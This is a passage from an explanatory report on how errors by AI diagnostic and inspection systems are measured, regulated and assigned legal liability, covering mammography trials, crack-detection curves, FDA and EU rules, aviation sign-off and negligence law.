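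| A disease that appears later | That the patient is ill now | The disease may have begun after the examination |

A successful repair is weaker evidence than it seems. To fit a new starter motor, a mechanic has to disconnect and retighten its cables, which can cure a bad connection. Suppose the diagnosis of a failed motor has a 70% chance of being right. A new motor starts the car 95% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. When the car starts, the chance that the diagnosis was right is:

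(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.88

If the car still does not start, the chance falls to 14%, so a failed repair is much more informative than a successful one. The mechanic could check the diagnosis by testing the old motor on a bench or putting it back to see whether the fault returns, but few customers would pay for that. Medicine has the same problem. Many rashes clear up without treatment, so a patient's recovery after using a cream does not confirm the diagnosis.

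### Verification bias

People usually check the cases an agent flags but few of the others. This uneven checking distorts the agent's measured accuracy, a problem called verification bias.

In this example, an agent inspects 1,000 machines, of which 100 are faulty. It flags 80 of the faulty machines and 90 of the sound ones. Engineers open all 170 flagged machines but only a random 5% of the 830 that the agent passed. The last row shows what they would find on average.

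| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all opened | 80 | 90 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 |
| Passed and opened | 1 | 40.5 |

The engineers know of 81 faults, and the agent flagged 80 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 99% when it is really 80%. The bias lowers its apparent specificity to 31% (40.5 ÷ 130.5), although the true figure is 90%.

To correct this, the engineers give each sampled machine a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being opened. Each machine in the 5% sample therefore counts as 20:

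missed faults = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

sensitivity = 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

The same weight turns the 40.5 sound machines into 810, which restores the specificity to 90%.

The corrected figure can still be far off, because it is based on very few faults. The sample has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none of the 20 missed faults, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%. If it contained two, the figure would be 67%. Opening a quarter of the passed machines would reduce the chance of finding no missed fault to 0.3%.

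The sample also has to be random. If the engineers opened only machines that customers had complained about, they might find faults in 10 of 41 machines. With a weight of 20, they would estimate 200 missed faults, although only 100 machines are faulty.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Doctors can find out which cancers a screening programme missed by waiting to see which women are later diagnosed, since they cannot biopsy thousands of apparently healthy women. A cancer that screening did not detect is called an interval cancer if it is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

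Follow-up can considerably change an AI system's measured accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a system that scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for suspicion. It gave the top score to 93% of the 949 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only 40% of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. If a top score counts as an alarm, the system's sensitivity was 80% across all the cancers. The lowest score went to 26 cancers, of which 23 were interval cancers, so an audit that compared the AI only with the radiologists' findings at screening would have overlooked those 23.

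The strongest evidence of this kind comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test autonomous use.

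| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

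The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than 20%, which the upper limit of 18% narrowly rules out. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

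The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not prove that fewer cancers escaped. The trial's sensitivity is:

cancers detected at screening ÷ (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had kept its 6.4 detected cancers but had the other group's 1.76 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78%, so about two-thirds of the improvement would have remained. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, but most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European experts interpret as a sign of real benefit.

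An interval cancer is also not always a mistake. It may have grown quickly after the screening or been invisible on a mammogram, as *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains. Researchers can re-examine the earlier images to separate these cases from oversights. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did this for 429 women, with two radiologists classifying each earlier mammogram as a true negative, as showing minimal signs, or as a false negative. Such a review has its own bias, because a faint shadow is easier to recognise when the reader knows that a cancer followed.

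### Searching for cracks of known size

Engineers can avoid the wait by testing an inspection on parts whose cracks they have already measured. In a probability-of-detection trial, inspectors or software search the parts, and the engineers record each crack as a hit or a miss. They then fit a curve that relates the chance of detection to the size of the crack, *a*. One common form is:

POD(a) = exp(β₀ + β₁ ln a) ÷ [1 + exp(β₀ + β₁ ln a)]

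β₀ sets how easy cracks are to detect in general, and β₁ sets how quickly detection improves with size.

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve to a narrow AI detector, using 239 photographs of cracks with known lengths, and obtained β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858, with length in millimetres. They compared it with two curves for human inspectors, one from an earlier experiment by Campbell and colleagues and one from a DNVGL industry recommendation. The percentages below are calculated from the three formulas.

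| Crack length | AI detector | Inspectors, Campbell | Inspectors, DNVGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |

The last figure in Campbell's column is an extrapolation, because that experiment had no cracks longer than 150 mm. The comparison also has a weakness that favours the AI. The photographs came from routine inspections, and Kompanets and colleagues knew the crack lengths because inspectors had marked them on the steel. The test therefore left out any crack that the inspectors had missed. The marks may also have helped the software find the cracks.

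The detector's threshold was very low, so it raised false alarms in 20% of the images, and it still missed about 10% of the cracks. Kompanets and colleagues accepted the false alarms because a person can dismiss them, whereas a missed crack may keep growing.

Engineers often summarise a curve by *a*₉₀, the size at which the chance of detection reaches 90%. For the bridge detector this is about 117 mm. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) cites a saying in the field that the largest flaw an inspection might miss matters more than the smallest it might detect. The standards body ASTM (2023) warns that an inspection able to detect a flaw of one size may still miss a larger one.

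A stricter figure, *a*₉₀/₉₅, is the upper 95% confidence bound on *a*₉₀, and it allows for the limited number of cracks in the trial. If a detector finds 29 out of 29 cracks of one size, engineers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such cracks, because a detector with a lower rate would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047).

Making parts with realistic cracks is expensive, so Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated X-rays of a weld containing 105 cracks. Five inspectors searched the images twice, about a week apart. Detection varied most from crack to crack, but also between inspectors. In early sessions, when the inspectors could adjust how the screen displayed shades of grey, they missed far more cracks. Xia and colleagues discarded those results and repeated the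 sessions with controlled settings.

Xia and colleagues also point out that four inspectors examining 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector examining 400. Similarly, running an AI model ten times on the same 50 photographs shows how consistent it is, but provides little evidence of how it would perform on other photographs.

No one seems to have published curves of this kind for general multimodal models. A company could produce one for a repair assistant by testing it on photos of drive belts with cracks of measured lengths, and on photos of undamaged belts to count false alarms.

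### Checks after release

A curve or trial describes a system under the conditions of the test, and those conditions can change. For a camera, Kompanets and colleagues give a formula for the detail in a picture:

pixels per millimetre = 1 ÷ (θ × d)

Here θ is the angle that one pixel covers, in radians, and *d* is the distance in millimetres. A camera with θ = 0.000125 records 2.7 pixels per millimetre from 3 metres and 1.3 from 6 metres. The detector found fewer cracks at lower resolutions, so a factory that moves a camera or buys a cheaper one should repeat the test.

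A software update can improve one kind of result and leave another almost unchanged. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers detected at screening would have expected it to catch more interval cancers too.

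Owners can also track the share of cases that the agent flags. In the example of 1,000 machines it was 17%, and chance alone would usually move it by no more than about two percentage points. A jump to 25% after an update would be a reason to investigate, although the machines themselves might be in worse condition. The share can also stay steady while the agent misses more faults, because new false alarms can replace the faults it no longer detects. Owners could discover this by auditing a random sample of passed cases, or by running each new version on the same set of photographs with confirmed diagnoses.

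Some errors are visible only across many cases. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 are ill. No single result is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The paper proposes that manufacturers send regulators quarterly updates on performance and on changes in training data or conditions of use.

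### What incident reports can establish

When a medical device may have harmed someone in the United States, the manufacturer must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, examined reports about devices that use AI. It focused mainly on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations.

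TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe injuries to at least 10 patients between late 2021 and November 2025. Two of those patients had strokes and later sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

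Reports involving TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25, which is worrying but does not show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. Reuters does not give the number of operations, and if surgeons' use of TruDi grew by the same factor, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Publicity or a new reporting policy could also have increased the count. To establish whether the AI had contributed, an investigator would need the recorded instrument positions, the patient's scans and the software version from each operation.

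The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* states that reports alone cannot establish the cause of an event or how often it happens. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the FDA does not know how often each device is used. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern problems such as a broken cable or a patient who would have become ill anyway.

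Even when a diagnosis is confirmed to be wrong, the software may not be the cause. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who received a negative result from a heart analysis in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result was wrong. The manufacturer found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. In the same set of 943 reports, the two classified as deaths both stated that the device was not responsible. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional.

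Manufacturers often explain reported errors themselves. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and told Reuters that the device had missed only one. The company attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data but declined to explain fully what had happened.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than an incident report, because the company has decided that something needs correcting. The correction may be a software update, and the product may stay on the market.

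Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all 182 recalls came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for factors such as the type of manufacturer.

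Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a less certain link between missing clinical studies and recalls. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but only 43 of the 903 devices overall. In the full statistical model, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, with a range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Problems with how people used the devices had a stronger link to recalls, though that estimate was also very uncertain.

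Recall counts depend on how widely a product is used and how closely its maker looks for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but larger sales could also reveal more faults. The study excludes software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a maker could correct a diagnostic error without adding to the recall count.

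### Why wrong repair advice is seldom recorded

A driver who replaces a working starter motor on a chatbot's advice will probably try the next suggestion or call a garage. The garage may fix the car without hearing about the chatbot, and the chatbot's developer may never learn that the original part worked. None of them normally has a duty to report the mistake. Regulators collect complaints about dangerous cars and appliances, but bad advice about a safe car is not a defect in the car. Medicine has a similar gap, since Babic and colleagues note that doctors who find a tool unhelpful may simply stop using it.

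A repair app could ask its users a week later whether the repair had worked and what the fault had turned out to be. Verification bias would still affect the answers. If 600 of 1,000 diagnoses were right, and 30% of the users with a right diagnosis replied but only 10% of the others did, the company would receive 180 reports of success and 40 of failure, so its apparent accuracy would be 82% instead of 60%. Phoning a random sample of users, including those who had not replied, would give a better estimate.

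## Approval before use and who must sign

A company can sell a car-repair assistant without any outside body testing it first. Software that detects skin cancer normally needs approval because it is a medical device. Whether a product needs approval depends mainly on its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. The same multimodal model can therefore need approval in one product but not in another.

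### Intended use in the United States

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) repeats the legal definition of a medical device, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" and products for treating or preventing disease. An app sold to identify melanoma is therefore a device, even if it does little more than pass photographs to a general model. The definition does not cover an app sold for cataloguing tattoos, although its model could also describe a mole beside a tattoo.

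The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. For a Class II device, the maker usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need full approval, based on evidence that they are safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through the De Novo process, which creates a category that later products can join.

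In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided it meets four conditions. The most important one here, set out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. It must also work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and make its recommendations to health professionals. Finally, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying primarily on the recommendation.

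A program that suggests causes for symptoms typed in by a doctor may therefore be exempt. An added feature that analyses photographs of the patient's rash is not, however well it explains its answers. The distinction is reasonable, because a doctor can look up a guideline that the program cites but cannot easily check how a model interpreted an image. The exemption doesn't cover consumer apps either. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers.

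The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA did not ask for public comment and that neither document specifically mentions AI. Critics had argued that the 2022 guidance on decision support imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The condition on medical images, however, is in the statute, so the FDA could not have removed it by rewriting its guidance.

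Under the wellness guidance, the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. A product does not qualify if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds. For example, a sleep tracker may suggest seeing a professional but may not name sleep apnoea. A chatbot that responds to a photograph with "this may be melanoma" would not qualify. Failing to qualify would not by itself make the chatbot a medical device, because the legal definition depends on intended use.

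### General chatbots that accept photographs

*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that ChatGPT Health might fall under FDA regulation if it were intended for diagnosis or treatment, which OpenAI denies. Lawyers disagree about how much legal weight such a denial carries.

*AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that a maker cannot escape regulation merely by stating what its product is for. It criticises OpenAI's advertisements for ChatGPT Health for mentioning no safeguards against people using it to diagnose an unexplained illness. But according to the law firm Mintz (2023), a company's knowledge that people use its chatbot for medical advice is generally not enough to make the chatbot a medical device. The company must promote or encourage that use in some way.

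These two positions can be reconciled. A general chatbot that happens to accept a picture of a mole is close to the case Mintz described, while a health product that invites people to connect their medical records is closer to promotion. If an advertisement showed someone photographing a rash and being told the name of a disease, a disclaimer would probably make little difference.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, found that two popular language models readily gave the kind of decision support expected of a medical device, although the FDA had not authorised any language model for that purpose. The finding is a reason to consider regulating such models, but a model's ability to give this support isn't evidence of its maker's intended use.

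It is also unclear which company would need approval. An FDA paper on AI devices for mental health notes that the foundation models inside such products may not be medical devices. If a start-up built a mole-checking app on Gemini, the start-up would need authorisation, but Google might not. An update to Gemini could still change the app's diagnoses, even if the start-up didn't change its own code.

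In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper imposes no requirements, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. The FDA is considering whether makers should show that a device recognises urgent cases, stays within its stated purpose and explains its uncertainty. For riskier products, makers might first run the software in a clinic without letting its answers affect care.

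The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Some legal experts doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the FDA regulates products and the states license doctors, but a system that conducts a whole consultation resembles both a product and a doctor.

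For now, the rules are strictest where a professional is most likely to notice a mistake. Software that marks a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist needs FDA authorisation. As of January 2026, generative AI was largely outside the agency's oversight, according to *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026), even though a patient using a chatbot alone may rely on it more heavily than a doctor would.

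### Device classes in Europe

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, as shown in the product's label, instructions and advertising. Rule 11 then classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause.

| Class | Software in this class | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Software outside the groups below | Usually the maker alone |
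| IIa | Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment | A notified body |
| IIb | As IIa, where a decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | A notified body |
| III | As IIa, where a decision could cause death or irreversible harm | A notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products. If it approves a device, the maker can apply the CE mark and sell it throughout the EU. An app that checks moles for melanoma could belong in Class III, because a false all-clear might be fatal.

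The European Commission proposed changes to Rule 11 in December 2025. It wants to avoid placing software in a high class when the effect on patients is limited, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The change could also affect which software must comply with the AI Act.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess it. That requirement covers diagnostic software in Class IIa and above but generally not Class I. If a revised Rule 11 moved a product down to Class I, its maker could avoid both the notified body's assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

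Those duties include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping automatic logs, and achieving appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

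Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every diagnosis, so a hospital could use a diagnostic system autonomously under the Act, provided that competent staff oversee how it performs and can intervene. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU has postponed most of these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The table gives the new dates, taken from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

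| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and most other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, through its own safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Diagnostic devices still need a CE mark during the delay. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the AI Act's duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption for existing models gives makers a reason to leave an old algorithm in place, which keeps past test results valid but could delay improvements.

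The rules for medical devices may change again. The Commission had proposed taking these devices out of most of the AI Act, but the Parliament and Council decided in May 2026 to keep them in, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. On 3 December, the Parliament's public health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a reform that would remove requirements duplicated in the AI Act and medical device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the AI Act to keep applying as it does now, arguing that existing provisions already simplify compliance for device makers.

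The amended Act regulates factory inspection less strictly. It covers an AI component of a product only if it is a safety component, and it excludes systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. It probably wouldn't cover software that looks for scratches on a phone case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system may still be covered if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A built-in camera that stops a press when it detects a worker's hand is a clear example.

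### Two systems approved for autonomous use

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route because no similar device existed. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a specified camera. The software then recommends a visit to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, or another test in 12 months if the result is negative. No clinician has to interpret the images.

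The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It did not cover people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or those who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. These limits exclude patients who need to see a specialist regardless of the software's result.

Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues tested the system on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. They set the minimum sensitivity and specificity before the trial began. An independent reading centre made the reference diagnosis using wider photographs of the retina and a second type of scan, so it did not depend on the pictures the software used. The FDA reported a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%.

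The system could not grade about 4% of patients. When a picture is too poor to grade, the software prompts the operator to take another, and staff can use drops to widen the pupil. If the pictures are still too poor, the patient goes to an eye specialist.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, the software cannot grade 40, and a fifth of the other 960 have the disease. At the FDA's rates, the software would correctly flag 168 patients and wrongly flag 81. Including the 40 it could not grade, 289 patients would go to a specialist. The other 711 would receive a negative result, which would be wrong for 24 of them. Yearly testing gives the clinic another chance to find the missed cases if those patients return.

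DERM, the skin-lesion system, received a Class III CE mark in 2025. The mark permits the company to sell DERM for autonomous use, but does not oblige the NHS to pay for it or a hospital to let it discharge patients alone. NICE has separately recommended that the NHS use DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, and only for adults on the urgent skin cancer pathway.

The evidence for DERM is weaker than that for LumineticsCore in one respect, because not every lesion in its studies was biopsied. The two systems handle failures similarly. A person assesses any lesion that DERM cannot, and neither system counts a missing result as an all-clear. By contrast, if a chatbot user's photograph is too dark, nobody books an appointment for them.

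### Signatures in aviation

Medical approval applies to a product, which may then diagnose thousands of people without anyone signing an individual result. Aviation regulators also approve products in advance, but they require a signature after each maintenance job. Under US federal rules, nobody may fly an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved its return to service. That person may be a certified mechanic or work for an approved repair station or airline. The record must describe the work and include the date, the signature and the certificate number. The signature covers only the work described, so a mechanic who signs for a new fuel pump is not approving the landing gear.

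The EU has a similar system under Regulation 1321/2014. Authorised staff at a maintenance organisation issue a certificate of release to service once they have verified that the work was done properly. They may not issue it if they know of a problem that endangers flight safety.

If software examines borescope video of 80 engine blades and passes them all, an inspector still has to sign because the software is not certificated. US rules also require maintenance staff to follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the manual calls for an inspector to examine each blade, the inspector cannot simply use the software's result instead.

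For the most safety-critical work on airliners, the person who did the job may not carry out the required inspection. This rule covers people, not an AI model that recommends a repair and then checks photographs of the finished work. The reason for the rule still applies, because a model that misread the part once may misread it again.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends treating AI as a tool and keeping responsibility with people. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before release from those that keep learning in use, which are harder to assure. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by its level of authority, from assisting a person to acting with little supervision. One of its examples is software that detects damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. In November 2025, EASA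 proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

None of these documents authorises software to release an aircraft. The 2026 amendments require the European Commission to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

A signature identifies who is responsible, but automation bias could still lead an inspector to sign without looking carefully. Aviation reduces this risk with training, written procedures and audits, but there seems to be no published test of how well inspectors catch AI mistakes.

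### Car and appliance advice

For ordinary machines, the law more often regulates the person who does dangerous work than the source of advice about it. In Britain, anyone paid to work on gas appliances must be on the Gas Safe Register. In the United States, a technician needs federal certification to open a heat pump's refrigerant circuit, but anyone may clean its filter. A chatbot can give instructions for any of these jobs without a licence, because it only provides information.

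The AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in supplying gas and electricity, but not a chatbot that tells a homeowner how to repair a boiler. The Act requires little of the company offering such a chatbot, other than informing users that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. General laws on product safety and misleading advertising may also apply, but they do not usually require advance approval.

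There are good reasons for such light rules. Mistakes in many repairs cost little, and people who have no garage nearby or can't afford one may have no better source of advice. Approval would also be very expensive for a product that covers thousands of machines. The LumineticsCore trial needed 900 patients to test one question about one disease. Even 100 cases for each of 1,000 common faults would require 100,000 repairs with confirmed causes, and the developer might have to repeat part of the work whenever the model changed.

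These reasons are much weaker for brakes, gas and high voltage, where a wrong answer can harm people who never consulted the chatbot. A bad brake repair can kill a pedestrian, and a gas leak can destroy the house next door. Rare errors also add up. If a million people a year asked for help with their brakes and one answer in 10,000 led to a dangerous repair, there would be 100 more dangerous cars each year.

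Roadworthiness tests are only a partial safeguard. Most cars over three years old in Britain need a yearly inspection, which could reveal a badly fitted brake, but the owner might drive for months before the next one. Many American states require no regular safety inspections.

Regulators could instead set rules for particular tasks. An assistant might be allowed to diagnose a flat battery or a blocked filter, but have to stop and refer the user to a qualified person before giving instructions for opening a gas valve or a high-voltage circuit. This would preserve most of the benefit of cheap advice, but it would frustrate skilled amateurs, some of whom might turn to a chatbot with fewer restrictions.

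The rule would work only if the assistant recognised the hazard. FixBot should have been able to do this with Sean Hollister's monitor, since its own instructions mentioned discharging the tube.

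## Who is liable when the diagnosis is wrong

Approval rules and required signatures prevent some but not all dangerous diagnoses. A person hurt by one can sue for compensation, and whoever has to pay is liable. Most claims are either for negligence, where the injured person must prove that someone was careless, or for product liability, where they must prove that a product was defective. In Europe, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took every reasonable care.

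### A missed melanoma and a brake leak

Two invented cases show how the claims differ.

A nurse photographs a patient's mole with an app built on another company's multimodal model. The app labels the mole benign, and a hospital dermatologist approves the result after a few seconds. Nine months later, the patient learns that the mole was a melanoma, which has since spread.

A driver notices a wet patch inside a wheel and takes the car to a garage. A mechanic photographs the patch, and an AI repair assistant classifies the liquid as harmless water. The mechanic tells the driver that the car is safe. The liquid is actually brake fluid. Two days later the brakes fail, and the car injures a cyclist.

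| Possible defendant | What the claimant must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The driver ignored a warning, such as a soft brake pedal | A mechanic had declared the car safe |
| Dermatologist or mechanic | A competent colleague would have recognised the danger or checked further | The fault was hard to see |
| Hospital or garage | An employee was careless, or the employer chose or supervised the tool badly | The tool was suitable and staff had training |
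| App maker | The app was defective or carelessly designed | Its error rate was low and disclosed, or staff ignored the instructions |
| Model developer | The model was defective and caused the app's mistake | The app maker's design or settings caused it |

The claimant must also prove that the mistake caused the injury. A patient who ignored advice to return if the mole changed might receive less compensation, but is not a defendant, because nobody else was hurt.

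In many countries, the driver's compulsory insurance would pay the cyclist first. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the garage or the app maker. If the driver had photographed the leak at home, there would be no mechanic or garage to sue.

### Negligence and the professional standard

A malpractice claim in the United States or Germany generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The duty is seldom disputed, since a dermatologist clearly owes one to the patient and a mechanic owes one to the people whom faulty brakes might injure.

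A breach means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner. In England, a doctor is usually not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and that practice is logically defensible. A missed melanoma can therefore be an error without being negligence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* warns that hindsight makes this distinction hard to apply. A fairer test would be to mix the photograph with others and show them all to dermatologists who do not know the outcome.

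The mechanic is in a weaker position, because a confirmatory test was cheap. Checking the brake fluid level and pressing the pedal would have taken a few minutes. Some American courts weigh such a precaution with a formula from a 1947 case, under which leaving it out is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the check cost $10 and skipping it created a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500,000 accident, the mechanic should have done it, because $10 is far less than the expected loss (P × L) of $500.

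An employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by giving a dermatologist ten seconds per case. If the hospital lets the app discharge patients without review, no dermatologist made the decision, so the claim would concern the app and the hospital's choice to use it that way.

Causation is easy to prove for brakes that fail within two days but much harder for a cancer. Suppose S₁ is the chance of a cure with prompt treatment and S₂ the chance after the delay. If the patient is not cured, the chance that the delay made the difference is roughly:

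(S₁ − S₂) ÷ (1 − S₂)

If a delayed diagnosis reduced a patient's chance of a cure from 90% to 60%, and the patient was not cured, the probability that the delay was the cause is 75%. Of every 100 such patients, 40 are not cured, and 30 of those would have been cured without the delay. That is enough where a claimant must show that the delay more likely than not caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had wrongly judged a cancerous lump harmless, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The same calculation gives 23%. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the patient would probably not have been cured anyway. Some American states award compensation for a lost chance.

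### How mock jurors judge radiologists who disagree with AI

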